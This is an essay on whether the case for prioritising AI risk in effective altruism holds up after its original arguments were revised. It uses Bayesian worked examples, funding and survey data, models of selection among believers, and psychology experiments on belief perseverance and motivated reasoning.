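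AI's share of funding can also rise without anyone rating AI work more highly. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) described global health being squeezed in favour of AI and other longtermist work, while total funding had been falling since 2022. Commenters objected that the figure for GiveWell was about $155 million too low, and that the fall came entirely from global health while other fields were stable or growing. The post's author later added data that changed some of its conclusions. If funding for global health falls for reasons unrelated to AI, AI gets a larger share of the total even if its budget stays the same.

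Budgets also reflect far fewer people's opinions than surveys do. When Karnofsky changed his mind, a large part of the movement's money could be redirected, whatever the typical member thought. Survey respondents in 2024 would have divided resources almost evenly between the long-term future and people alive today, but the largest funder has moved towards AI much faster than that division would suggest.

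### What the specialists now estimate

Fifty-nine people attending a summit on existential risk in February 2026 estimated the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. The median answer was 25%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. At a conference on global catastrophic risks in 2008, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 19%.

These two numbers, eighteen years apart, are close, but they come from different questions. The 2026 question included futures in which people survive but are not in charge. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and was not sure that such a future would be bad. The typical estimate of extinction may therefore have fallen even though the headline figure rose. Both questions covered every kind of danger, so neither gives a figure for AI alone.

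The summit's organisers also asked which work should get more resources, which allows a version of Lewis's check within a single cause. 73% of respondents wanted more work on the danger that people will use AI to seize power. Respondents leaned slightly towards less work on the danger that AI will take over by itself, and almost all of that lean came from those who expected AGI after 2032. Asked to choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more money or people, only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of fourteen, well below advocacy and policy.

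People who still relied on the classic argument would probably have put technical research near the top, so the shift in arguments seems to have changed this group's recommendations. One critic objected that the organisers had chosen attendees partly for their shared outlook and had given them memos about AI-enabled seizures of power. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had decided which memos became prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them.

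## How much should confidence fall when one argument replaces another?

Garfinkel cut his estimate of the danger from AI roughly tenfold as he became less convinced by Bostrom's arguments, while AI kept rising as a priority in the surveys of effective altruists. How far someone's confidence should fall depends on how much the old argument had added to it and how much the new one adds. The odds rule that the driver used on her mechanic applies here too.

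Suppose Ruth thinks about twenty problems might deserve to come first. Before she hears any arguments, she gives AI a 5% chance of being the right one, or odds of 1 to 19. She then reads argument A and judges that she would be nine times as likely to meet an argument this good if AI should come first as she would be if it shouldn't. Her odds rise to 9 to 19, so she is now 32% confident.

Ruth can give an argument a likelihood ratio, even though an argument isn't an observation like a coin landing heads. She observes that somebody has produced an argument she finds this convincing, and people can usually argue more convincingly for claims that are true. The psychologists Hahn and Oaksford defend using probabilities to measure how strong arguments are, but they claim only that such a theory is "at least in contention", and that it will take much more research to show that it works.

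### Losing one argument and finding another

Five years later Ruth decides that A is wrong. Her confidence should go back to 5% but no lower, because a bad argument for a claim is not evidence against it. If the only witness against a man turns out to have been in another city that day, the jury should go back to what it thought before the witness spoke.

Ruth then hears a new argument, B, with a likelihood ratio of 3. Her odds become 3 to 19, a probability of 14%. She is more confident than at the start, but less than half as confident as when she believed A.

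Ruth can stay at 32% only if B is as strong as A and she had not counted it before. If she had known about both arguments all along, and they were independent, she should have multiplied their ratios to get 27, which would have made her 59% confident. Losing A should then take her down to 14%. If she was at 32% when she had both arguments, and stays there after losing A because she still has B, she is now giving B credit that she didn't give it before.

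This is a problem for anyone who defends AI risk prioritization with Dai's point that many of the supposedly new arguments were old. People who knew those arguments from the start should already have counted them, so they can't use them to make up for the confidence they lost when other arguments weakened.

Most people probably lose only some of their faith in an argument. Suppose Ruth comes to think that A deserves a ratio of 3, and B, which is new to her, also has a ratio of 3. The two ratios multiply to 9, so she is back at 32% without having made any mistake. But the gain would match the loss exactly only by coincidence. If many people revised their arguments honestly, we would expect some to end up more confident than before and others less.

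### When supporters went looking for the new argument

So far Ruth has treated B as if she had come across it by chance. Suppose instead that when A failed, people who already put AI first went looking for a replacement. Because they are clever and numerous, they have a 95% chance of finding an argument as persuasive as B if AI should come first, and an 80% chance if it shouldn't. B's ratio is now 0.95 divided by 0.8, or 1.19, which raises Ruth's confidence that AI should come first from 5% to 6%.

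Even if B is word for word the argument that brought her confidence to 14%, it is now filtered evidence. Unless she can check every step herself, she learns less from the fact that somebody found it.

Because such searches nearly always succeed, Ruth could have learned a lot only if this one had failed. Supporters fail to find a persuasive argument 5% of the time if AI should come first and 20% of the time if it shouldn't. Failure is therefore a quarter as likely if AI should come first, and it would have lowered her confidence from 5% to 1.3%.

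Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, prove that finding no good argument for a claim should lower a person's confidence in it if three conditions hold. First, she is unsure how many good arguments for it exist. Second, the more there are, the more likely the claim is to be true and the less likely she is to find none. Third, if she knew how many there were, finding none would give her no further evidence about the claim. They accept that, by the same reasoning, finding no good argument against a claim should raise her confidence in it, so a person who has found none on either side can't count only one of those failures. Ruth should therefore ask whether critics have looked for good arguments against putting AI first. If few have looked hard, as Garfinkel complained, she can't infer much from their failure to find any.

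Supporters might also offer a weak replacement argument. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) tested how people respond to weak evidence from someone arguing for one side. They told 723 people that two contestants could see five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long. One contestant wanted to convince a judge that the sticks' average length was over five inches, and the other that it was under. Each could show the judge one stick.

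The experimenters first asked participants which stick each contestant would show, then had them act as the judge. About two-thirds had expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these people saw a weak one, such as a six-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "longer", they moved towards the opposite conclusion, averaging 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The other participants averaged 50.1.

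The suspicious judges reasoned sensibly, and Ruth could treat a weak argument with the same suspicion if its supporters had searched hard. But the judges knew that sticks could be up to nine inches long, whereas Ruth can't be sure what a strong argument would have looked like.

Supporters could also offer Ruth many arguments. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo accepted that a conclusion is generally more likely to be true if more arguments support it. But he thought quality mattered much more than quantity, because people can easily make up weak arguments. Ruth's figures support his view. To match A, she needs two independent arguments with a ratio of 3 each, or thirteen with a ratio of 1.19 each.

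### Where a person starts

Ruth started at 5%, and someone who started elsewhere would end up with very different confidence after hearing the same arguments. In short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Garfinkel wrote that some people who worry about AI seem to start not far from 50%. They ask how the world would look different if AI weren't going to kill everyone, as if they needed evidence to lower their estimate. He said he often starts low and needs arguments to raise his. He was discussing the chance of catastrophe, but the arithmetic is the same for Ruth's claim about priorities.

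| What has happened | Starting at 5% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts A (ratio 9) | 32% | 90% |
| Gives up A | 5% | 50% |
| Then finds B by chance (ratio 3) | 14% | 75% |
| Or hears B from a motivated search (ratio 1.19) | 6% | 54% |
| Or learns that the search found nothing (ratio 0.25) | 1.3% | 20% |

Someone who started at 50% can lose her best argument, replace it with a very weak one and still think the claim is more likely true than not. Her confidence falls from 90% to 54%, but if asked only whether she believes the claim, she would still say yes.

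Garfinkel also suggested why people might go on worrying about AI when their arguments fail. Someone who first hears of a possible threat to human survival might reasonably give it a 10% chance of ending badly, and think it 90% likely that she would worry less if she understood it much better. Climate scientists have gained some of that understanding from models they can partly trust and records of past climate changes. People studying AI have mostly had loose analogies and abstract arguments. If one of these fails, they may know no more about how AI will turn out than they did before they heard it, so they go back to 10%.

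Garfinkel thought it could be quite coherent to worry more about AI than about other risks for this reason. But the worry depends on the number a person started with, and he admitted it is very unclear how to choose that number.

### Separate routes to disaster

Ruth's arguments were all about a single claim, but many arguments about AI describe different ways it could cause a disaster, so someone who gives up one argument can keep the others. In a chapter on catastrophic AI risk, Kaj Sotala emphasises that things could go wrong in several ways, any one of which could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

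*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* names two ways of combining such dangers. In a conjunctive model, disaster requires several conditions to all be true, so it can't be more likely than the least likely of them. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, so disaster is at least as likely as the most likely of them. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI used a conjunctive model, whereas Soares has argued that the risk is disjunctive.

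Suppose Ruth thinks AI could cause an existential catastrophe in three independent ways, each with a probability of 3%. An AI might take over, someone might use AI to build a terrible weapon, or AI might lead to a war between great powers. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or 91.3%, which leaves an 8.7% chance of catastrophe. If she gives up the argument about takeover and replaces it with nothing, the chance falls by about a third, to 5.9%. That is still above the 1 in 30 that Ord gave for engineered pandemics, so if the two problems were equally neglected and equally tractable, she could reasonably keep ranking AI above pandemics.

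But the three routes probably aren't independent. They may all depend on the premise that AI will become powerful enough to transform the world. In the table below, each route still has a 3% chance overall, but in every row after the first it can happen only if the shared premise is true.

| Chance that the shared premise is true | Chance of each route if it is true | Chance of catastrophe | After giving up one route |
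|---|---|---|---|
| No shared premise | – | 8.7% | 5.9% |
| 30% | 10% | 8.1% | 5.7% |
| 6% | 50% | 5.3% | 4.5% |
| 3% | 100% | 3% | 3% |

As the shared premise becomes less likely and accounts for more of each argument's uncertainty, the extra routes add less. In the last row, three arguments give the same estimate as one, because the only thing that could prevent any of the disasters would prevent them all. Ruth's estimate therefore stays the same if she gives up one route, which might look like a refusal to change her mind. But if she gives up the premise, her estimate falls to zero in every row except the first.

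When someone says that AI risk has many independent arguments for it, we should ask what would have to be false for all of them to fail together. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* points out that conjunctive and disjunctive models are both simplifications, and that in a real case some conditions may have to hold together while others are enough on their own.

The routes could also make one another more likely. Kasirzadeh describes how damage from AI to markets, democratic institutions and public trust could build up until a modest shock brought down several of them at once. Suppose one of Ruth's routes runs through AI-driven disinformation, which also accounts for one percentage point of the 3% she gives each of the other two routes. If she decides that the disinformation won't be serious, she loses that route, and the others fall to 2% each. Her total drops from about 8.7% to 4.0%.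 If she had treated the routes as independent, it would have dropped only to 5.9%.

### General arguments and specific scenarios

Arguments for prioritizing AI also vary in how specific they are. A very general one is that AI may well transform the world this century, and that if it does, influencing how this happens is probably one of the best ways to improve the long-term future. A more specific one describes how a disaster would happen, for example by companies handing over decisions to AIs until people can no longer correct them.

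The general claim is true if any of the specific stories is true, so it is at least as likely as any of them. If critics refute a particular story about takeover, they have refuted one reason for worrying about transformative AI, but a person who relied only on the general argument need not change their view much.

Very little follows from a vague claim. We would be right to say that something is badly wrong with the climate and that people are probably to blame, but nobody could tell from this what to do. Once we say that greenhouse gases are warming the planet, it is clear that cutting emissions would help.

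One effective altruist illustrated the problem with an imaginary conversation. Alice, who works on AI safety, persuades Bob that AI will have a huge impact and that people should try to steer it. Bob agrees, and mentions racial discrimination by AI and the use of AI in war. Alice then tells him to work on training AI with human feedback, so that it doesn't pursue goals nobody intended, and he does. But nothing she said supports choosing that work over campaigning against military AI. She used a general argument to convince him that AI mattered, then told him what to do based on a specific argument he had never heard.

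By itself, the general argument can justify looking into AI seriously, and perhaps paying for a variety of work on it. It can't show that the next million dollars would do more good on AI than on pandemics, because that requires some idea of what the money would buy. Ngo recognised this gap and tried to fill it by guessing that AI would develop faster than the industrial revolution did, so fewer people would hold power during the change and it would be easier to influence how things turned out. This is plausible, but it is more specific than the general argument, and someone who now expects slow and widely shared progress can't rely on it.

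A specific scenario can justify a project if the scenario is likely enough and the project would help. If the scenario turns out to be wrong, the project loses that justification. A researcher who studied how to contain a machine that suddenly became superintelligent, and who no longer expects one, may still believe that AI is the most important problem, but she needs a new reason to think that her own research is important.

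Moving from a specific argument to a general one also makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. The classic argument already assumed that AI would transform the world, so anyone who accepted it had also accepted that general claim. If she now falls back on the general claim, she has no new evidence, only the part of her old argument that nobody refuted. Her confidence should fall by whatever the refuted part had added.

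### Is the change itself evidence?

All this concerns how good the arguments are. Ngo thought that the mere fact that people had changed their arguments was a further reason for doubt, and this was what he and Dai disagreed about in the comments on his post. Ngo suggested three explanations for the changes:

- Newcomers joined the field because of the original arguments, came to disagree with them and developed their own.
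- Some of the people who first made the arguments changed their minds.
- The original authors had overemphasised some of their beliefs, or readers had misunderstood them, so that only the emphasis changed.

Ngo doubted that any one of these explanations accounted for everything. He said that none of them reflected badly on anyone, since nobody should expect a field to get everything right the first time. But he thought the first two would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety.

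Dai replied that even an important field would have some newcomers who disagreed and some founders who changed their minds. Such changes should therefore count against a field only if there were more of them than we would expect in an important one, and he didn't think there were. Ngo answered that the expected amount was "not a special point". He had learned that there were more changes than he had assumed, which lowered his opinion of the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good", and so slightly lowered his confidence that the field was important.

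Dai then realised he had misread Ngo. He had been thinking of someone who had never taken the changes into account, such as a person who left the field early and came back years later. He agreed that Ngo's reasoning made sense.

Suppose someone is 50% confident that AI should come first. She thinks there is an 80% chance that people would have changed their arguments by now if the priority is right, and a 90% chance if it is wrong. When she learns that they did, her confidence should fall to 47%. She would expect the change even if the priority were right, but it still counts slightly against the priority because she would expect it a little more if the priority were wrong. Dai's rule leaves out this comparison between the two probabilities.

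Dai was right that the amount matters, though. We can keep the same figures and divide the changes into moderate and large ones.

| How much the arguments changed | Probability if the priority is right | Probability if it is wrong | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Moderately | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A great deal | 30% | 40% | 43% |

A moderate amount of change is equally likely either way, so it shouldn't alter her confidence. Dai thought roughly this about AI safety. Someone like Ngo, who had assumed that the arguments changed moderately and then learned that they had changed a lot, should lower their confidence from 50% to 43%.

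These are small changes compared with Ruth's fall from 32% to 14% when B replaced A. Most of the drop in confidence comes from losing a good argument, and only a little from the suspicion that people were protecting their conclusion. The two also overlap, as when Ngo's discovery lowered his confidence by lowering his opinion of the original arguments. If Ruth has already read A closely and rejected it, she won't learn much more from hearing that others did too. An outsider who can't judge the arguments can learn more from how often the experts have changed them.

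The figures of 80% and 90% are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If people who were right about a priority changed their arguments 40% of the time instead of 80%, someone who started at 50% confidence should drop to 31%. To estimate these rates from evidence, we would need to look at other people who worried about a technology before it existed.

### People who feared the bomb before it existed

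Barnes's comparison with an imaginary early movement against nuclear weapons is useful here. If its members could have had a jumble of reasons for a sound worry, a figure close to zero would be wrong.

There was no such movement, but the physicist Leo Szilard had the worry. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises Katja Grace's study of him for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Szilard secretly patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, eleven years before anyone built a nuclear weapon. He correctly predicted that physicists could set off such a reaction, that a weapon using it would be thousands of times as powerful as any bomb of the day, and that such weapons could be crucial in the conflict with Germany. Because he was right about something so specific, he is a better model for someone with one well-developed argument than for a movement with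 many.

People who worried about nuclear weapons had some reasons that later failed. The mathematician Richard Hamming recalled that shortly before the first test, a man asked him to check a calculation of how likely the bomb was to ignite the whole atmosphere. Hamming found nothing wrong with the arithmetic, but he couldn't vouch for the formulas because nobody could do experiments at those energies. The test didn't ignite the atmosphere. Someone who had mainly feared such a fire could have dropped that fear the same day and kept worrying about nuclear war, and nobody would now accuse her of motivated reasoning. Nuclear winter later became another reason to worry, and a reader of Ngo's post pointed out that people couldn't have predicted it at the time.

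Szilard's case is closer to the charge against AI risk prioritization than a list of reasons held at the same time, because one reason fails, others replace it and the concern turns out to be sound. It also shows that little about priorities follows from being right about a danger, since it is still unclear how much good Szilard did. MIRI reports that his patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention. He persuaded other physicists to withhold sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie published a paper that led several countries to start weapons programmes. Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but this may not have mattered much, because the Germans were far behind for other reasons.

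The comparison is persuasive largely because we know in hindsight that the worry was justified. People at the time disagreed about whether nuclear weapons were an existential threat, even when the weapons had just been invented, according to the forum post *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, which introduces a paper on the history of the bomb.

Hindsight also makes the imaginary movement's reasons look better. Ngo suspected that other reasons would have been credible then but seem silly now. We tend to remember the ones that turned out well, so the movement looks more sensible to us than it would have to people at the time. AI safety researchers don't get this benefit, because nobody yet knows which of their reasons will seem silly.

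To compare the two cases fairly, we have to imagine someone in 1935 who doesn't know how things will turn out. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that the worry about atomic bombs is sound. He then notices that the people who worry keep changing their reasons, which he thinks is 80% likely if they are right and 90% likely if they are wrong. He should lower his estimate from 10% to 9%. Given what he knew, this would have been right, even though the worry was sound.

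## Can a field hold a conclusion fixed when no member reasons badly?

The man in 1935 notices that the reasons people give for worrying about atomic bombs keep changing, but this may be because different people are giving them. Suppose 100 people work on some danger and 80 of them rely on one argument. Over the next five years, nobody leaves or changes their mind, and 300 newcomers join for a different reason. The share who rely on the first argument falls from 80% to 20%, yet everyone in the field still thinks the danger deserves their work.

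The conclusion stays fixed because people accept it before they join the field. Hardly anyone takes a job in AI safety if they think it's unimportant, and those who come to think so often leave. So we would expect the members of almost any field like this to agree that it matters, whether or not their arguments are good.

### Who changed their reasons?

Ngo gave three possible explanations for the new arguments about AI: newcomers developed them, veterans changed their minds, or people only changed their emphasis. Each explanation implies something different about motive.

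A newcomer who joined because she feared a gradual loss of control, and who never expected a sudden jump, can't have invented that reason to protect her conclusion, since she has kept both. But the newcomers Ngo described first accepted the original arguments and later replaced them. By then they had careers in the field, which gave them a motive to keep the conclusion.

Veterans who changed their minds had that motive too. They also had a motive to keep defending arguments they had made in public, so giving those arguments up is evidence that they were honest about them. It is weaker evidence that they were honest about the priority of AI risk.

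If people only changed their emphasis, their reasons may not have changed. A reader who replied to Ngo thought this was mostly what had happened, because successes in narrow tasks had made it easier to believe that people could build every component of a superintelligence themselves. If an AI needs five abilities to take over the world, and not five hundred, nobody has to assume that it will acquire most of them by improving itself. This explanation is plausible because those successes came from outside the field and would have led people to talk less about self-improvement. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* suggests that some of the apparent change also comes from confusing fast progress with sudden progress.

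A sceptic on the forum LessWrong thought the change counted against the old arguments even if different people had made the new ones, because newcomers would have reused the old arguments if they had found them convincing. Someone replied that a researcher can write about a problem missing from *Superintelligence* without thinking the book is wrong. That seems right, because researchers are supposed to find new problems. It is stronger evidence against an old argument when newcomers say they reject it, as many did with the argument about a sudden jump.

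### Why the people who know the arguments agree

Advocates sometimes point out that most people who have engaged closely with the arguments accept them. The economist Philip Trammell explained how this could happen whether or not their conclusion is true, and *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes his explanation at length.

In Trammell's model, people come across an unusual claim, such as that AI safety is the best use of charitable money or that Sikhism is true, and hear a first round of arguments for it. Each person judges the strength of these arguments with a random error that averages zero. Those who find the arguments too weak leave. The others say what still bothers them, hear a second round in reply, and again leave or stay.

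Suppose 1,000 people start, the case has five rounds, and 80% of those who hear each round find it convincing.

| Round | People who hear it | People who accept it | People who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| 2 | 800 | 640 | 160 |
| 3 | 640 | 512 | 128 |
| 4 | 512 | 410 | 102 |
| 5 | 410 | 328 | 82 |

Of the 410 people who have heard the whole case, 328, or 80%, believe it. If all 1,000 had heard all five rounds, and accepting one round made nobody more likely to accept another, the same 328 would have accepted every round, but they would be only 33% of the group.

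The believers will also feel very secure, because whichever round a sceptic rejected, four out of five people who heard it disagree with her. If the third round contains a serious mistake, the 128 people who left then may have spotted it, but the believers all missed it, and none of them needs to have been dishonest or careless.

A true claim should have better arguments, so suppose that 80% of listeners accept each round if the claim is true and 70% if it is false. Among people who have heard all five rounds, 80% or 70% then believe the claim, so a "yes" from one of them chosen at random gives an outsider a likelihood ratio of only 1.14. Of the original 1,000 people, 328 accept all five rounds if the claim is true and 168 if it is false. A "yes" from a random member of that original group, if she had been made to listen to every round, would therefore have a ratio of 1.95. Outsiders would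 learn more from the number of people who left, but people who lose interest early seldom say so publicly.

In the comments, the LessWrong user Raemon described becoming convinced partly by reading the critics. Raemon had at first doubted the case for AI risk because clever arguers might have made it sound convincing, but over four years the critics' replies seemed to miss the main points. This is some evidence for the case, but Trammell's model predicts that believers will have this experience even when they are wrong. Noosphere89 replied with a similar point.

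Noosphere89 also quotes a writer called 1a3orn, who thought that bad early arguments could protect later ones from criticism. Email fraudsters who say they are from Nigeria put off suspicious people at once, and then deal only with people likely to pay. A movement that puts off critics with an implausible first argument, or a rude leader, will likewise face fewer objections later. 1a3orn thought this could happen whatever the movement's members intended.

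### What happens after more rounds

One reader doubted that departures could protect a false claim for long. The people who stayed may have happened to hear the most persuasive arguments first, but after enough rounds they will also hear the weak arguments and the rebuttals. They should then reject the claim too, and may understand the question better than those who left early.

The example supports this if we extend it to twenty rounds. Of the about 134 people who hear the tenth round, only 12 accept all twenty, so 91% end up rejecting the claim. But a true claim would lose people in the same way if one unconvincing round were enough to make them leave. The reader's point works better if people weigh everything they have heard, because their random errors then tend to cancel out, and most people should accept a true claim and reject a false one.

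One way this correction can fail is that people stop asking whether AI risk should be prioritized. Someone who has accepted five rounds of arguments may take a job in AI safety, and most of what she reads will then be about how to reduce the risk rather than whether it should come first.

Their errors may also not be random. When an error comes from a person's standards, she will repeat it in every round. Another reader imagined a society in which half the people trust only scripture and the other half trust only scientific reasoning. The first half seriously discusses judgement day and the second AI, and neither would change its mind if forced to read the other's arguments.

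Close readers might also agree for a reason unrelated to departures. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"* argues that AI could cause a catastrophe in many separate ways, so anyone who studies the case in detail will probably find at least one convincing. If each of five independent arguments convinces 30% of readers, 83% will accept at least one. But readers who hear more arguments also have more chances to accept a bad one, so this agreement isn't strong evidence either.

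Trammell's model is too simple in one respect, because people who reject the usual arguments don't always leave the field. Rohin Shah, one of the four optimists AI Impacts interviewed, worked on AI safety anyway. A commenter on the model observed that most sceptics who had engaged with the arguments thought humanity would probably survive, which is different from thinking the problem isn't worth working on. The people who remain may therefore agree that AI risk deserves work but disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is.

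Other people may leave without saying so. *Why so little AI risk on rationalist-adjacent blogs?* asks why bloggers who know these arguments well hardly write about them. It suggests that some may disagree that AI is a major near-term threat, but also that bloggers may find the subject hard to write about, feel they don't understand it well enough, or see little demand for it. So we can't tell from their silence how many found the arguments unconvincing.

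### Why converts mostly move in one direction

Lewis also noticed that effective altruists seemed to move from global poverty to far-future causes more often than the other way. Those who worked on the far future seemed to him generally cleverer and better informed, though he wasn't confident of this. If able people who have compared two causes tend to choose one of them, that would normally be a reason to favour it.

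Global poverty is much better known than AI risk. People who could be persuaded by either cause usually hear about poverty first, so most of them start there. Suppose 900 people start with poverty and 100 with AI, and 10% of each group switch when they learn about the other cause. Ninety people then move to AI and ten move to poverty, even though the two causes are equally persuasive.

Lewis thought an obscure cause would also tend to reach people who were already well informed, which could explain the difference in ability. He concluded that we might see the same patterns even if the better arguments favoured global poverty. Most people in the 2019 survey who had switched causes had moved towards the long-term future, but Lewis's point weakens this as evidence that the arguments for that cause are more persuasive. To compare how persuasive the causes are, we would need to know what proportion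 of each cause's supporters switched after hearing the arguments for both.

### What people remember

In 2020 effective altruists argued about whether individuals had changed their minds or new people had arrived. Garfinkel, whose own estimate of the danger had fallen sharply, recalled that a few years earlier people had wondered whether to recommend a PhD in machine learning, because AGI might arrive before the student graduated. He was confident that average views had since changed, and he suspected an "epistemic mishap".

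Max Daniel, the reader of Garfinkel's post who thought few people had changed their minds, remembered the main positions as already in place by mid-2016. By summer 2017 he was hearing, including from staff at important organisations, that something else had replaced Bostrom and Yudkowsky's view of the risk. He couldn't recall anyone seriously saying that there was no time for a PhD. He thought the average view had moved because younger people had joined, and they tended to have a background in machine learning and to agree more with Christiano than with Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. He gave Shah, Adam Gleave and Garfinkel as examples.

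Shah, whose memories were closer to Garfinkel's, replied that none of the three had a machine-learning background. He had studied programming languages, Gleave had worked on distributed computer systems, and Garfinkel was in international relations. Shah suspected that they had all chosen the machine-learning approach because they disagreed with MIRI's. Daniel corrected his comment but still had the impression that more people with a machine-learning background were arriving.

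The correction matters because Daniel's first version made the newcomers' opinions look like a by-product of their training. If Shah is right, they had considered MIRI's approach and rejected it. But they were still newcomers, so the average opinion could have shifted without any veterans changing their minds. Surveys that question different people each year can't show whether any did. We would need to ask the same people the same questions several years apart.

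Daniel also described how people could keep working towards one goal while disagreeing about the reasons. He thought the field had made little progress on several basic disagreements, and that people on different sides had sometimes mostly stopped discussing them. He had shared an office for months with people whose views he thought were badly wrong, without ever talking to them about it. He didn't think this was necessarily bad, because groups that can't agree may do better to pursue separate plans.

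### Deference

Garfinkel and Daniel agreed that people had deferred too much to each other. Daniel remembered people in 2016 and 2017 interpreting short, cryptic remarks they had heard third-hand from some supposed authority. At one point people around him were excited because "people at OpenAI had short timelines", meaning they expected advanced AI soon, but nobody seemed to know who these people were or how soon they expected it. He thought an online course in machine learning would usually have been a better use of the time.

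Deferring to people who know more is often reasonable, but it can hide a change in what those people think. Suppose ten people in a group of 100 have studied whether AI should come first, and the other 90 adopt the majority view among the ten. If seven of the ten think it should, 97 people in the group will hold that view. If one of the seven changes her mind, 96 will. A newcomer who counts opinions will see almost no change, although support among the ten has fallen from 70% to 60%.

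People may also defer to a view that nobody holds. Garfinkel accepted another commenter's point that effective altruists had often underestimated how uncertain and optimistic prominent members were about AI. Someone who wrongly believes the experts are nearly sure of disaster can reasonably defer to them and end up far more worried than they are.

Good criticisms can fail to spread for similar reasons. Garfinkel warned in a slide that if people had only recently noticed the problems with the classic arguments, they should also doubt their ability to judge new ones. Dai objected that people on LessWrong had noticed many problems, and that his own pessimism had never rested mainly on those arguments. Garfinkel agreed that Grace and the economist Robin Hanson had published good criticisms more than a decade earlier. His warning still applies to most of the field, because the criticisms had been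 available and few people had acted on them.

### Jobs, grants and status

Money and status could also keep a conclusion in place, but it is easier to show that someone has an interest in a belief than to show that the interest affected the belief. The host of the 80,000 Hours podcast told listeners before an interview with Karnofsky that Open Philanthropy was 80,000 Hours' biggest supporter and that Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, was president of an AI company. So 80,000 Hours, which ranks the world's problems, depends on a funder with strong views about that ranking.

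Karnofsky came to believe that the risk was real about six years before Amodei and her colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021, so her job there can't have caused his belief, although it could make the belief harder to give up. To find out whether Open Philanthropy's money affects what 80,000 Hours recommends, we would want to know how similar organisations with other funders rank AI.

Grants can also change a debate without biasing anyone. Suppose 50 people think AI should come first and 50 think it shouldn't, and a funder pays 20 of the first group to work on AI full-time. They will write more than the others, go to more conferences and train more students, so a newcomer will mostly hear their side even though everyone says what they believe.

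Employers don't all push in the same direction, however. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that from about 2022 companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI restricted what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee, who asked to stay anonymous for fear of retaliation, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, legal and communications staff who looked for anything unflattering in papers and blog posts. The former employee said most of their comments were about how the work would look rather than whether it was right, and thought this affected which projects people were willing to take on. This is one person's account of one company, but it suggests that some of the people who know most about AI have a professional reason to say less about its dangers.

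Status is harder to document. Daniel's stories suggest that a few people's opinions were very influential in 2016 and 2017, but the stories don't show that anyone claimed to worry about AI in order to be admired.

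## What separates motivated reasoning from learning in a record of beliefs?

Suppose someone had asked Ruth every month for several years how confident she was that AI risk should come first, and why. If her reasons changed and her confidence didn't, we might suspect her of motivated reasoning. But psychologists have found that people can keep a belief after losing the evidence for it, even when they have no reason to want it to be true.

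### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, describe two experiments on 60 female high-school students and 144 female undergraduates. The students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters told some that they had done well and others that they had done badly, regardless of their actual performance, and later explained that the scores were made up. The students understood and accepted this, but the false scores still affected how they rated their own ability.

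A student might want to keep thinking she was good at reading people, but she would hardly want to think she was bad at it. In the second experiment, other students watched the test and overheard the experimenters admit the deception. They also kept their false impressions of the students they had watched.

In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) chose a subject that mattered even less to participants. In their second experiment, 60 Stanford undergraduates read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one. For half the students, the successful firefighter preferred risky choices and the unsuccessful one preferred cautious choices. For the other half, the preferences were reversed. The experimenters later told two-thirds of the students that both cases were invented. Half of these students had already written an explanation of the pattern they saw.

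All the students then estimated how often good and bad firefighters would take the risky option in five new situations. The table gives the estimate for good firefighters minus the estimate for bad ones, in percentage points.

| What the students did | Risk-taker had succeeded | Cautious man had succeeded | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned that the cases were invented | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
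| Explained the pattern, then learned | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Learned without having explained it | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

Once the students knew that the cases were invented, the two groups should have given about the same answer. But 45% of the gap between the groups' answers remained among students who had explained nothing, and 84% remained among those who had written an explanation. Each percentage comes from only ten students, so both are rough.

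Explaining might have this effect because the students' explanations sound just as plausible after the case that prompted them turns out to be fiction. Some students had written about a brave firefighter who saves people while a timid one stands by, and others about a careful firefighter who weighs the dangers before he acts.

Anderson and colleagues accepted that a student could reasonably keep some of her new belief, because even an invented case might have made her think of something true about firefighting. That can't justify both groups' persistence, since their beliefs had moved in opposite directions. The experimenters could see this only because they had two groups to compare. In one student's record, unreasonable persistence would look the same as having learned something from a bad example.

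Ruth may likewise keep putting AI first because she once worked out in detail how AI could cause a catastrophe, and the story still seems plausible to her. Someone who only wants to know how far to trust her may not care whether this or motivated reasoning is the cause, since her confidence is too high in either case. But to accuse her of motivated reasoning, we need to show that she wanted the conclusion and that this affected how she reasoned.

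The 1975 experiments suggest one way to tell belief persistence from motivated reasoning. When the experimenters also explained how false impressions survive, students generally lost their false beliefs about themselves. If Ruth's confidence falls after she hears about this research, she probably just hadn't noticed that she was relying on an old story. If it doesn't, her reasoning may be motivated, or she may have other good reasons for her belief.

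### Stricter tests for unwelcome results

In an influential review, Kunda (1990) distinguished two kinds of goal. People with accuracy goals use the beliefs and strategies they think most appropriate, while people with directional goals use those they think most likely to give the conclusion they want. People's goals should show in how they treat welcome and unwelcome evidence.

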